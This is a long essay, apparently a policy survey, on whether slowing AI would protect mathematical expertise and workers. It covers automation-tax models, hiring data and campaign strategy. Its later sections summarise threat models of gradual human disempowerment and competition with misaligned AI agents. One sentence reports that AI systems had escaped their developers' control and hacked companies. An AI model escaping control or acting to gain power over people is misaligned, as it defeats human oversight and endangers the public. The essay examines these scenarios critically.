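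A reader objected that this argument is about AI much like that of July 2025, whereas AI companies were predicting what far more capable systems would do. The objection looks stronger now that AI has solved famous problems. A sufficiently capable system might find the good papers and build on them without waiting for anyone to read them. Science could then progress quickly, which would answer the worry about progress, but people might understand less and less of it.

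### A library of every proof

Daniel Litt, who considers the loss of human expertise unlikely, has the most attractive reply to these fears. Understanding AI quotes his thought experiment about a library that contains a proof of every theorem, with excellent guides who can find and explain any proof. Litt thinks a mathematician there would be thrilled and would immediately start asking questions. The mathematician would still have to understand the answers.

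AI already gives some readers useful guidance that the readers of Thurston's difficult papers didn't have. Vasiliy Neckrasov, a graduate student at Brandeis University, used to face 500-page textbooks without knowing whether they would help with his research. Now AI directs him to the parts he needs, and he feels more motivated to read them.

New concepts can also make a long literature shorter. Boaz Barak thinks abstraction can keep results understandable, and Thurston gives examples of this. The word "manifold" replaced a cumbersome description involving ten determinants, which made the idea much easier to communicate. If AI becomes good at finding such concepts, it could make mathematics easier to learn even while producing more of it.

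Litt's library shows that people could still understand mathematics, but not that enough of them would make the effort. The visitor he imagines is a mathematician who already has years of training and a favourite problem, but a student needs a reason to put in those years. Students left the field of foliations partly because little credit remained to be won, and a better explanation of Thurston's theorems would not have changed that.

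AI could also make it easier to avoid the effort of understanding. Akshay Venkatesh of the Institute for Advanced Study worries, in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), that mathematicians may lose direct experience of understanding. Narayanan and Kapoor compare using AI to avoid this effort to taking a forklift to the gym. Gowers, who thinks models are already quite good at explaining proofs, wonders what would happen to mathematics as a shared activity if AI taught everyone separately.

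### Experts as a check on AI

If people rely on AI's results, somebody has to be able to tell when they are wrong. In mathematics, a program called Lean does much of this checking. But the Leiden working group points out that errors can enter when somebody translates a statement into a form the computer can read. Lean may then accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem, and it takes a person who knows the subject to notice.

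Gowers thinks false proofs have become less of a problem since September 2025, because the best models make fewer errors and translation into Lean has improved. He recently had a complicated paper translated into Lean without knowing the language. Tao still sees a growing gap between how fast AI can generate proofs and how fast people and software can verify and digest them.

Most sciences have no equivalent of Lean, so they depend more on human judgement. When Kirgis and colleagues had AI agents do machine learning research, it took the original authors to recognise that the results were not good enough. If AI did alignment research and nobody could evaluate it, people would have to trust the systems they were trying to check. Training experts therefore matters for safety, at least in fields such as machine learning and computer security, though the connection is much weaker for number theory.

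The need for scientists to check AI does not yet make protecting their field a reason for a slowdown. A new undergraduate may take ten years to become an independent researcher. If AI becomes dangerous within a few years, the people who check it will be those already trained, and losing this year's students will hardly matter. Those experts might badly need more time, but the reason to give it to them would be the danger, not the future of their field. If the danger is decades away, the supply of students matters much more, but funders also have longer to secure it.

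### What slower AI would preserve

A pause in training new models would not stop existing models from solving problems that students could otherwise work on, and companies could keep using those models to work through lists of open problems. To prevent that, companies would have to limit how they use AI, for instance by leaving some problems alone or by withholding a solution while people are still working on it. Either limit would be more targeted and far less disruptive than slowing AI for everyone.

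The few months that Amodei's waiting period might add would not help much either, because a doctorate takes several years. A slowdown of five or ten years could help substantially if universities used the time to find new ways to train researchers.

Measures to protect human understanding could start without a slowdown. Universities could hire and promote people for explaining results, as Gowers's idea about credit implies. Journals could require a human account of the main argument in any AI proof, as the Leiden group suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor propose that only work that is hard to automate, such as new theories, should count towards a scientist's career. They also want developers to test whether a research tool improves its users' understanding as well as whether it saves them time.

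The best argument for a slowdown is that such reforms may come too late. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that efforts to change how science rewards people have consistently failed, because of inertia and because scientists learn to game any new measure. If AI changes research faster than universities can respond, the targeted remedies will remove little of the harm. But universities that have resisted reform for decades might also waste five extra years. A general slowdown would also delay AI's benefits in medicine and other fields, to protect expertise mainly in the fields where AI can already do most of the work.

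For now, the possible loss of human understanding is a good reason to change funding, publishing and training, but it does not justify a general slowdown on its own. The case for a slowdown would be stronger if researchers began leaving the fields needed to check AI faster than anyone could train replacements.

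## When does economics favour slowing automation to protect workers?

Economic theory favours slowing automation when displaced workers need time to find new work, cannot borrow in the meantime, and belong to a group that the government cannot easily compensate. In most models that reach this conclusion, the recommended policy is a temporary tax on using new machines. Two economists also estimated the effect of slowing technical progress itself and found no gain.

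### Why economists usually prefer compensation

When a machine does someone's job for less money, society still gets that work done, plus whatever the displaced worker does next. The people who gain could therefore pay for all of the worker's losses and still be better off, as users of online booking could have done for travel agents. Slowing the technology shrinks the gain that would fund this compensation.

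Some arguments for slower automation also assume that an economy contains a fixed amount of work, so that every task a machine does leaves less for people. This mistake is known as the lump of labour fallacy. Suppose AI lets one programmer do the work of two, and the price of software halves. If customers then buy three times as much software, employers need 50% more programmers, but if customers buy only one and a half times as much, employers need 25% fewer. Higher productivity can raise or lower employment in an occupation (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, 2026), and the result depends partly on how strongly demand responds. Customers who save money on software can also spend it on other things, which employs other people.

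None of this guarantees that people will do the new work. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors say people still had work after earlier waves of technology because human ability is general. An equally general AI system might do the new tasks as cheaply as the old ones. New jobs may also come too late for those who lost the old ones, and *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) argues that job losses show up before job creation. The economic case for slowing automation is mostly about how people get through the period in between.

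### A worker who cannot borrow

In this invented example, a worker earns $40,000 a year. If her employer adopts AI at once, she loses her job and spends a year retraining, earning $15,000 from part-time work. She then moves to an occupation where AI has made people more productive, and earns $70,000. If the employer waits a year, she keeps her wage, retrains in the evenings and changes jobs without a gap. But the new job pays only $40,000 in the second year, because AI has not yet raised wages there.

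| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer adopts AI at once | $15,000 | $70,000 | $85,000 |
| Employer waits a year | $40,000 | $40,000 | $80,000 |

Immediate adoption gives her more money in total, but most of it comes in the second year, too late to help her in the first. If each doubling of what she spends in a year makes her better off by the same amount, we can compare the two cases by multiplying her incomes in the two years. In thousands of dollars, this gives 15 × 70 = 1,050 with immediate adoption and 40 × 40 = 1,600 with a delay, so she is better off if the employer waits.

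She would prefer immediate adoption if she could borrow. With an interest-free loan of $27,500 in the first year, she could spend $42,500 in both years. More generally, let *w* be the wage she keeps in each year if the employer waits, *b* her income while retraining and *v* her income afterwards. Without credit, delay is better for her if

*w*² > *bv*.

With free credit, it is better only if

2*w* > *b* + *v*.

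When the first condition holds and the second does not, as here, the whole benefit of delay comes from her inability to borrow.

A grant of about $7,900 in the first year would remove that benefit by making her as well off under immediate adoption as under delay, since 22.9 × 70 is roughly 1,600. A loan of about $13,200, which she would repay, would do the same. If early adoption is worth more than $7,900 to everyone else, they can pay the grant and still be better off.

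The example also assumes that she uses the extra year to retrain. If she starts only when the AI arrives, the delay only postpones her bad year.

### Taxing machines while workers move

*Inefficient Automation* (Beraja and Zorzi, 2024) puts a similar worker into a model of a whole economy. Automation lowers wages in some occupations. Workers there have to wait for a chance to move, may spend time unemployed or retraining, and permanently lose some productivity because not all their skills transfer. They expect to earn more eventually, so they want to borrow, but they soon reach their credit limit. Firms decide how much to automate by discounting future profits at the market interest rate. To a worker who has run out of credit, a dollar today is worth much more than that rate implies. Firms therefore automate too much, even by the standards of a government that doesn't care about inequality.

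Beraja and Zorzi fitted the model to American wages since 1980. Automation takes 16 years to get halfway to its final level without intervention, and 22 years under the best policy. A tax on automation starts at about 5%, rises to 7% over a decade and falls to roughly zero by year 25. Workers in automated occupations gain the equivalent of 0.80% more consumption, while other workers lose 0.19% and new generations lose 0.08%, for an overall gain of 0.20%.

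This gain is modest, and the estimate is fragile. In their 2022 working paper, Beraja and Zorzi put it at 4%, twenty times as much. In a 2023 draft, they also say the outcome would be efficient if workers could insure themselves before their occupations were automated. Nobody sells such insurance, but the result shows that the case for slowing automation depends heavily on missing financial markets.

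The government could instead give the average worker whose job is automated about $20,000, which would help that worker as much as the tax does. Beraja and Zorzi object that these payments would total orders of magnitude more than the budget of Trade Adjustment Assistance, the American programme for workers who lose jobs to imports. This is a serious practical objection, but it would also apply to almost any generous policy for displaced workers.

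In *Optimal Gradualism*, Lehr and Restrepo (2024) arrive at a similar tax, mainly because they care about how unequally the losses fall. They estimate that only 2.7% of workers in disrupted routine jobs, such as data entry, left each year, a rate at which half would still be there after 25 years. Income in those jobs fell by 12% between 1985 and 2000 and recovered by 2025. Lehr and Restrepo calculate that a tax on automation of 7.5% to 10% in the first decade, then phased out, would have turned these workers' overall loss of 1% to 3% into a gain of up to 1%.

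The slow rate at which routine workers changed occupation also suggests that short delays would do little to protect workers. Lifland estimates that Amodei's waiting period would give office workers only a few more months. If they moved at the same rate, only about 1% would change occupation in that time.

### Slower adoption and slower research

Lehr and Restrepo distinguish between taxing automation and slowing the research behind it, which matters a great deal for AI. Suppose a machine does a clerk's work for $30,000 a year. A 10% tax raises its price to $33,000. Slower research could have the same effect by leaving companies with a machine that costs $33,000 to run. In either case the clerk can compete at a wage of $33,000. But the tax brings in $3,000 per machine, which the government can give back to people, whereas the less efficient machine uses up an extra $3,000 of real resources.

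A tax on adoption can help even when slower progress does not. Lehr and Restrepo estimate that slower progress in automating routine jobs or slower growth in Chinese imports would bring no gains, even without a tax. They also show that faster progress is always beneficial when the best tax is in place.

This result weakens the case for halting AI research to protect workers. It may not fully apply to AI, which could spread much faster than the technologies studied. *The Labor Market Incidence of New Technologies* (2025) compares the two and finds that companies adopted earlier automation gradually, which kept the transition close to its long-run pattern, but that slow movement between jobs severely limits how well the labour market can absorb rapid advances in AI. In Lehr and Restrepo's theory, slower progress can help in some circumstances when machines are untaxed. Anyone who thinks AI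 is such a case needs to show it with numbers and explain why a tax on using AI would not work better.

Both models also imply that the tax should be temporary. Once the affected workers have moved to other work or retired, the tax only makes production more expensive, and newcomers can choose other occupations. Protecting the old jobs permanently would keep drawing people into work that machines do better.

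The argument for a temporary delay depends on there being a better job to move to. In the example above, suppose AI can do nearly everything and the worker's second-year income falls to $10,000. Delay then helps her even if she can borrow, because it gives her another year's wage. But retraining no longer leads to a better job, and when the delay ends she needs an income that doesn't depend on work.

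### Robot taxes

Other economists ask whether governments that already tax income should also tax robots. Because an income tax depends only on what people earn, aid to low earners also goes to people who could earn more but choose to work less. A robot tax raises the wages of those who compete with robots, so it can direct help to them more precisely.

By Lehr and Restrepo's account, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles find that such a tax should last while the affected generations are working and fall to zero when they retire. Costinot and Werning, in *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, are concerned with lasting inequality, so their tax can be permanent. They find that the best tax may shrink as automation deepens and inequality rises, so raising the tax as robots take more jobs may be the wrong policy even for someone who cares only about inequality.

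The United States may be encouraging automation rather than slowing it. Beraja and Zorzi cite research showing that American taxes favour automation. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo argue for an automation tax because automation that is barely worthwhile adds little to productivity but still displaces workers. Removing a tax advantage for machines seems a sensible first step, since it requires no judgement about how fast AI research should go.

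A more radical alternative is to let automation proceed and share the profits with workers. *Optimal taxes and basic income during an episode of automation* finds that the policy that maximises workers' welfare taxes capital more than labour in the long run and uses the difference to pay workers a transfer.

### Models written with AI in mind

*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) describes how competing firms can automate more than is good for them as a group. Suppose a firm saves $30,000 by replacing a worker with AI, but the worker then spends $40,000 less, spread evenly across that firm and nine similar ones. The firm loses only $4,000 in sales, so it gains $26,000, while the ten firms together lose $10,000. With more competitors, each firm bears a smaller share of the lost sales, and automation goes further beyond the level that would be best for them all.

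The example works only if the $30,000 does not come back to these firms. If shareholders or customers spend it on the same products, much of the lost demand returns. The argument is therefore strongest when profits go to people who save them or spend them elsewhere.

Another reason to adopt a technology gradually is that its harms may be hard to undo. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), Acemoglu and Lensman consider a technology that may turn out to be dangerous and that an industry may be unable to abandon after adopting it. Slow adoption lets society learn about the danger while less is at stake. They focus on misuse rather than wages. The same logic could apply to employment if AI destroyed skills that were hard to rebuild, but ordinary job loss is usually easier to reverse.

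### Is AI displacing workers now?

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found no widespread job loss in payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million American employees a month through June 2026. Employment in their sample grew by about 6% after November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and by about 4% in the fifth of jobs most exposed to AI.

Young workers fared much worse. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10% in the others. Employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Employers seem to have hired fewer young people rather than dismissed more of them, and the decline is concentrated in occupations where people use AI mainly to automate tasks.

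The three economists call these facts descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the divergence began before ChatGPT's release, and the gap is larger in their data than in national surveys.

Remote work is the main rival explanation for the fall in junior hiring. Lambert and Schindler (2026) argue in *The Broken Ladder* that it makes junior staff harder to supervise and slows their learning, so firms prefer experienced people. They used records of 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from four countries. Occupations that suit remote work also tend to be exposed to AI, and the two rankings have a correlation of 0.77. When they analysed the two factors separately, a large difference in exposure to either one predicted a fall of about five percentage points in the junior share of hires by 2025. When they included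 both, the effect of remote work remained and the effect of AI mostly disappeared.

The timing helps their case, since junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT came out, as the economist David Deming told OPB (2026) in *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder*. But Brynjolfsson and his co-authors still find a gap after controlling for remote work, and the gap kept widening in 2026, after Lambert and Schindler's data end. The two causes may also work together. In Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, Deming suggests that the pandemic split junior office jobs into routine tasks that machines could handle.

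A study of the programming assistant GitHub Copilot avoids much of this difficulty because it does not depend on comparing occupations. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026) uses differences in when companies' contracts came up for review, which led some to adopt Copilot earlier than others. Early adoption reduced technical hiring by 29% at the firms whose timing depended on the review. Hiring of junior software engineers fell by roughly 40%, while hiring of experienced ones did not change. Remote work seems unlikely to have produced that pattern. However, the estimate covers hiring at only one kind of firm, and some people those firms turned away may have found jobs elsewhere.

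Unemployment among recent college graduates did not spike in summer 2026 compared with earlier summers, according to Fairlie and Wu's *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (2026). Nor did it rise significantly relative to unemployment among older graduates or young people without degrees. Fairlie and Wu used a national household survey covering June, July and August, and chose 2026 because it might be the first year in which enough workplaces used AI for its effects to show. Including people who said they wanted a job but fell outside the usual definition of unemployment raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but this broader rate did not increase significantly in 2026 either.

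This does not contradict the Copilot result, because a graduate who fails to get a programming job and works in a shop still counts as employed. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) cites a New York Fed figure of 42% for underemployment among recent American graduates in the second quarter of 2026, against 5.6% for unemployment. A single underemployment figure can't show whether AI pushed anyone into a worse job, but it does show why the unemployment rate alone could miss the problem.

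The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* reports that unemployment has risen over three years for young people with and without degrees. Since those without degrees are much less likely to work in occupations exposed to AI, a generally weak job market probably explains part of the rise among graduates.

AI is probably reducing entry-level hiring in programming, and perhaps in similar work, without yet causing mass unemployment. The models in which slower automation helps most fit this situation poorly, because they protect people who already have a job and are slow to leave it. In Beraja and Zorzi's model, new generations lose a little from slower automation because they can choose another occupation. A 22-year-old who has just finished a computing degree falls between these two groups, because they have no wage to lose but have already spent several years training.

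### Do the models fit scientists?

In some ways scientists fit these models well. Training an independent researcher takes about a decade, and much of what a specialist in algebraic topology knows is of little use in another occupation. A postdoc who has lived on a stipend through most of their twenties may have few savings and little access to credit. If AI suddenly eliminated such jobs, early-career scientists would face much the same problem as the worker in the example, but their retraining would take longer and cost more.

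The payroll evidence is a weak guide to whether this is happening, because it differs from national surveys mostly in education, health care and public administration, which employ many scientists (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026). The same paper, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, finds that young workers have lost ground in occupations that depend on knowledge people can write down, while experienced workers have gained in those that depend on knowledge from practice. If the pattern holds in science, someone with a new mathematics PhD has more reason to worry than someone who has spent fifteen years making a difficult experiment work.

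The models fit scientists' employers less well. Firms in the models automate whenever it raises profits, but many scientists work for universities and public laboratories, which have other aims. Governments also pay many scientists' salaries. Lehr and Restrepo argue for taxing machines instead of compensating people directly because officials may find it costly to tell who lost work to technology and who lost it through ordinary turnover. This is much easier for publicly funded scientists, because a research council already knows whom it pays, how much, and for what project.

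Compensation would also be affordable. If each displaced scientist needed $200,000, ten times Beraja and Zorzi's figure for the average automated worker, compensating 100,000 scientists would require a one-time payment of $20 billion. A slowdown that reduced American output by 0.1% for one year would cost more. Money would not restore the chance to make discoveries, but the models leave out that loss, so they can't be used to support a slowdown to prevent it.

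Research also benefits many people who do not pay for it. Lehr and Restrepo leave such benefits out, and say that their tax is in addition to any subsidy needed to get a technology adopted at the right speed. If AI helps medical researchers find treatments, the right subsidy could easily be larger than the tax. A government that followed the model might then encourage laboratories to use AI, even after allowing for the scientists who lose out.

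The best economic argument for intervening in science is that automation can reduce how much novices learn from experts. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025) models an economy in which experts pass on their skills to the novices they hire. When automation improves, the most skilled experts hire fewer novices, so more novices work for less skilled experts and learn less. Output rises at first, but the loss of skill gradually reduces the gain, and people can end up worse off overall.

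This could happen in a leading laboratory that replaces two doctoral students with AI. The head of the laboratory would get results sooner, but the students would find places with weaker supervisors and later have less to teach their own students. Hao and colleagues found that teams using AI had about a third fewer junior scientists, which is consistent with this, though they could not show that AI was the cause. Funders could pay leading laboratories extra for each student they train, which would make it worthwhile to keep the students while still using AI.

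## Should people who fear an AI catastrophe argue from job loss?

People who fear an AI catastrophe can honestly argue from job loss if they mean the loss of nearly all jobs, because people whom no employer or government needs may struggle to defend their interests. The loss of some jobs, even millions, is a different problem. Campaigners who use it to win support for a slowdown may get a law that protects jobs without reducing the risk of catastrophe.

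At a US Senate hearing in 2023, Senator Blumenthal reminded Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that Altman had called superhuman intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. "You may have had in mind the effect on jobs," Blumenthal said. People on Twitter mocked Blumenthal because Altman had meant extinction. In *Maybe job displacement is an extreme risk*, Jess Whittlestone finds the mockery reasonable but thinks the two threats may be more closely related than they sound.

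### One problem or two

Katja Grace went further in April 2026, arguing that AI unemployment and AI extinction are basically the same problem. She predicts that developers will build AI that does everything better than people, turn it into agents that act independently, and fail to give those agents the right goals. People will then, she argues, be competing for resources and influence with more capable agents that have other goals.

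An AI that killed everyone would win this competition in one step. Grace considers that an extreme case, and expects people to lose by more familiar means if it never happens. People now get what they want by earning wages, investing, making alliances, persuading others and taking part in politics. If they lost only their wages, the upheaval would be terrible but probably not fatal. But she finds it implausible that people could be too incompetent to employ and still compete with AI in politics or persuasion. Mass unemployment would be the most visible part of a general loss of power. She therefore doesn't treat the two as separate fears, and compares asking which one someone fears more to asking whether they wear a seat belt to avoid going through the windscreen or to avoid dying.

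The comparison is a little too simple, because mass unemployment requires only Grace's first prediction to come true, while extinction also requires the third. She accepts that AI could take every job without wiping anyone out if it cared about people in the right way. So alignment research might succeed in preventing extinction but save no jobs, and giving everyone a generous income might end poverty without making AI safer.

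An AI attack could happen without unemployment too, as Grace also accepts. A system could do enormous harm before any company used it to replace staff. By autumn 2026, AI systems had escaped their developers' control and hacked other companies, although AI had not yet caused mass unemployment.

Some economists suggest that people would still find work even if AI were better at everything, because both sides can gain from trade when each does what it is relatively good at. But this reasoning doesn't guarantee a wage that people can live on. If a machine can do a day's work for a dollar, nobody will pay a person much more than a dollar to do it. People who own land or shares could live on the income from them, as long as nobody took those assets away. Whether somebody would take them depends on who has power, which employment figures don't measure.

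### Firms and states that need no workers

Whittlestone builds on an account of gradual disempowerment that Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues published in 2025, in which people can lose power without any AI setting out to seize it. They argue that economies and governments have served people fairly well because they could not function without people to work, pay taxes and fight wars. Once AI meets these needs better and more cheaply, firms and states that keep relying on people will lose out to those that don't. A government funded by taxes on AI profits also has less reason to care what its citizens want.

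Voters could try to protect themselves with laws that keep people in work. But companies that profit from replacing people can spend that money influencing politicians and public opinion, so each loss makes the next one harder to prevent. Kulveit and his co-authors think the result could be permanent. An economy that mostly served AI might eventually stop maintaining the farms, power stations and supply chains that keep people alive.

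In *When The Future Doesn't Need Us*, Borretti argues that workers can in effect veto a political order by withdrawing their labour, and that they would lose this power if AI ran the factories, drove the trucks and fought the wars. Borretti thinks people worry about the poverty and loss of meaning that unemployment would bring, but too little about losing this veto.

All of this assumes that AI takes almost all valuable work and that people fail to keep high-level control of the AI that does it. Whittlestone calls such assumptions debatable but not unreasonable. One of her readers objects that nobody programmed computers 500 years ago, and that people using AI will find work we cannot yet imagine. This objection holds only if AI does not take the new work too.

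A universal basic income, the usual remedy for lost income, does not help much here. Whittlestone points out that giving people money to live on is very different from giving them power in a society where they have no jobs. She suggests asking which jobs people should keep so that humanity retains control, perhaps in politics, infrastructure and parts of the economy, and looking for political systems that tie power less closely to work. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a similar path from widespread use of AI to people being unable to afford to survive. It recommends managing how society adopts AI and making sure people's needs are met. Both remedies are targeted, but meeting people's needs would address their poverty and leave them dependent.

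### Votes and property without jobs

Retired people do not work, yet in most rich countries they have comfortable pensions and a lot of political influence. Perhaps everybody could live like that. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* develops this objection to the argument from job loss. If nobody earns wages, income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If AI systems earn wages, competition may drive their wages down to the cost of running them, because more copies are easy to make. Governments could also tax AI income at more than 50% and give the money to people.

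If AI made the economy ten times larger, a tax of one tenth of output would raise as much as the whole economy produces now. The main question is therefore whether governments would keep collecting that tax to support people they no longer needed.

Retired people are a poor guide to that, because those who support them expect to grow old themselves. Countries that depend on oil may be a slightly better one, since their governments already get much of their revenue without relying on most citizens' work. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Saudi Arabia has spent heavily on its citizens but given them little say in government. This suggests that strong institutions can survive the change, but that waiting until afterwards to build them would be unwise.

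Property may not be secure either. A guest interviewed by Wilbin points to kings who once owned everything and ended up as figureheads with little freedom to act. In an economy hundreds of times larger than today's, nobody might respect the ownership claims of people who neither produced anything nor made the decisions. The guest adds that this outcome is far from certain, and that keeping humans alive would be very cheap.

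*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* concedes that only a small fraction of people own much capital, and predicts that extreme concentration of power is the more likely result. If AI is aligned, a few dozen political and business leaders would have truthful AI advisers to warn them that they were losing control, and they would have strong reasons to listen. The essay estimates that all humans losing power despite aligned AI is a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. That is one person's rough guess, but the reasoning seems sound. It suggests that unemployment alone is unlikely to cause extinction, though that is very little comfort to people with no job and no shares.

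The essay also suggests leaving most of the work on this problem until later, since a gradual loss of power gives people time to notice and respond. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, likewise thinks people would fight back. He complains that accounts like Kulveit's include only feedback that makes matters worse, and treat people as onlookers. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Many of the workers AI threatens are highly skilled professionals, who may be better at organising. Jedlička also expects outcomes to differ between countries, and the European Union may be better able to absorb job losses because of its labour protections.

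Resistance does not always succeed, and Jedlička notes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. A strike by people whom AI has already replaced does not hurt their former employer, so workers would need to use their leverage while they still had it. This is a real argument for a slowdown, which would give them more time to do so. But the extra time would help only if workers won something that lasted, such as shares in the companies or constitutional protections.

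### Do scientists' posts matter here?

The argument from lost power is about workers as a whole. Researchers are well under 1% of the world's workforce, and no government depends on its number theorists the way it depends on lorry drivers, nurses and soldiers. If AI took over all of science and nothing else, people would keep almost all their bargaining power.

Some scientific posts might belong on Whittlestone's list of jobs to keep human. Testing AI systems for dangerous behaviour is a good candidate, and so perhaps is overseeing power grids or working with dangerous viruses. The reason would be that people in these jobs control something vital, so it would also cover some engineers and civil servants but not most mathematicians.

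Paying scientists to stay in their posts would not preserve their leverage either. If AI proves all the theorems, a mathematician on a state salary depends on the state's goodwill. This is tolerable for one profession, since other citizens can still put pressure on the state, but it would be much more worrying if everyone were in that position.

What happens to scientists' jobs may still be useful as a warning. If AI can do most of what researchers do, it can probably do much other office work too, and the first of Grace's predictions is closer to coming true, whether or not researchers' jobs are protected.

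### Using workers' anger to win a ban

Even if job loss and catastrophe are separate problems, job loss might help campaigners reduce the risk of catastrophe. Sterri and Skjelbred (2025), in *Automation and its Discontents*, argue that displaced workers could force governments to ban frontier AI research internationally.

Sterri and Skjelbred start from a proposal by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, who argue that preventing small AI accidents could backfire because the public will not support a ban if it never sees AI do harm. Safety campaigners might therefore do better to let accidents happen and use them to build support for a ban. Sterri and Skjelbred doubt that it is permissible to let people come to harm for such an uncertain benefit. They also think companies would dismiss a small accident as a fixable glitch, while a very large one might come too late.

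Mass job losses would be harder to explain away. They could bring in trade unions and small businesses at risk of bankruptcy because of AI. Labour movements might coordinate across borders better than a small elite of safety experts can. Workers would demand a freeze on AI to protect their jobs, and everyone would be safer from extinction as a side effect.

For this to work, the jobs have to disappear quickly. If they disappear slowly, some workers find new ones, governments placate the rest with small concessions, and people blame themselves for failing to retrain. Sterri and Skjelbred therefore suggest that campaigners who want to stop AI might, in the short run, support faster automation and oppose measures that soften it, such as labour protections, taxes on using AI and a basic income.

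Sterri and Skjelbred admit that this is ethically dubious, but think it better than exploiting accidents, since society usually accepts the harm automation does because nearly everyone gains in the long run. This defence seems weak, because automation is easier to accept when somebody helps the people it harms, and here the campaigners would want the losses to hurt. They also warn that sudden unemployment could bring authoritarians to power, worsen international tensions and leave more skilled people willing to misuse AI. The plan would need some campaigners to promote automation while others befriended its victims, and it might collapse if workers found out, which they could do now that it has been published in a journal.

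The strategy could also work too late, because companies can build a dangerous model long before most employers use it. Sterri and Skjelbred reply that investors will stop funding AI unless its products make money, so widespread automation should come first. But investors also fund companies for the profits they expect later, and OpenAI has already used unreleased models to produce hundreds of mathematical results. The job losses so far also don't look like the sudden shock that the strategy depends on. American employers seem to be hiring fewer young programmers but have not yet dismissed many experienced ones, and graduates who never get an interview may well blame themselves rather than AI.

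### What the public fears

Other campaigners want to work with people who have everyday worries about AI, without making those worries worse. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes a protest outside Anthropic's office in March 2026 that drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First says that rich men in San Francisco talking about extinction will not bring hundreds of people to a protest. He expects the protests that matter to be about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres. He argues that safety campaigners can't match the industry's money, so they need allies with power of their own.

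The polls that Transformer cites partly support him. In one from NBC News, American voters viewed AI more negatively on balance than they viewed ICE, the immigration enforcement agency. In a 2025 Seismic survey, existential risk ranked last among the public's concerns about AI in every demographic group, while job loss, cyberattacks and mass surveillance all ranked fairly high.

But a ranking of worries does not show which policies people would support. Someone may worry more about rent than about fires and still want strict fire regulations. In September 2023, 63% of Americans polled by the AI Policy Institute said regulators should actively prevent superintelligent AI, according to *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI*, a protest group's account of its own campaign. The figure is three years old and depends on how the pollsters worded the question. Still, it suggests that campaigners might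 persuade people to support a ban for safety reasons. It may be harder to make people care enough to vote or march for one, and their top worries probably matter more for that.

### Recruiting people on other grounds

A campaigner who spent about a year at PauseAI now thinks that extinction should be at the centre of everything the group does, even when a protest is about something narrower, such as Google DeepMind breaking a safety commitment. The campaigner once believed that people who joined for any reason would come to fear extinction, much as people who turn vegan for the environment often come to care about animals. The campaigner changed their mind after the organisers of Artists Against Generative AI, a Facebook group with 80,000 members, shared PauseAI's material and nobody took it up, and after campaigns about copyright got little attention.

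This is only one person's experience, mostly with artists, and a campaign about office jobs in 2026 might go better. PauseAI itself now has an appeal that opens with the threat to jobs. Other complaints about AI do seem to bring in members. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*, a PauseAI organiser estimates that about half of those who join care much less about extinction than about these complaints. The organiser sees a real risk that the group will become a vehicle for any hostility to AI, and tries to bring every conversation with politicians and journalists back to extinction.

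A commenter on Grace's 2022 essay on slowing AI likes most of her arguments, but finds that the arguments that catch on with the public are about lost jobs, copyright, disinformation and damage to relationships. The commenter objects that anyone who accepts those ought to oppose a large share of all technological progress, which has done humanity a great deal of good. This objection is close to Aaronson's question about the printing press. *Slightly against aligning with neo-luddites* expresses sympathy for artists whose income AI threatens, but argues that nearly free, personalised entertainment would be enormously valuable and that it would be a shame never to have it.

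The objection is strong against slowing AI to save some jobs, since most useful machines have put somebody out of work. It is much weaker against the argument from lost power, because there was never a risk that the printing press would make everyone unnecessary. Campaigners who talk about jobs can avoid the objection by making the argument from lost power, as long as they also say how uncertain it is.

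The commenter still thinks an alliance is probably a good idea, but worries that allies tend to blur their beliefs together. In *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency*, Carlini also wants people who worry about different harms from AI to stop fighting each other and persuade everyone else that there is something to worry about before arguing about remedies. *Conflicted on AI Politics* describes the awkwardness of hearing a bad argument for a conclusion one shares. Its writer has decided to keep objecting to such arguments, but to put more thought into pointing out where people agree. Safety campaigners have a practical reason to do the same. According to Transformer, the commentator Anton Leicht thinks their credibility as experts is one of their strongest assets.

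### A law written to protect jobs

Leicht mainly fears that a movement that tries to address everyone's concerns will drop existential risk. Politicians tend to write laws for the complaint they hear most, and most of the best measures against job loss would do little to prevent a catastrophe.

| Measure | Effect on jobs | Effect on the risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on replacing employees with AI | Protects existing posts | Small, because companies can keep training stronger models |
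| Ban on AI-generated art | Protects some artists | Almost none |
| Tax on automation | Slows job losses | Small, through lower revenue for AI companies |
| Pause on training frontier models | Protects only jobs that later models would take | Possibly large |

A ban on replacing employees could miss the most dangerous use of AI, which is an AI company using its best model to design the next one. If the company dismissed nobody, it would comply with the law. Sterri and Skjelbred argue that if using AI at work were banned, investors could keep paying for research while they waited for the ban to end. The models would then arrive all at once, more capable and less tested than if companies had introduced them gradually.

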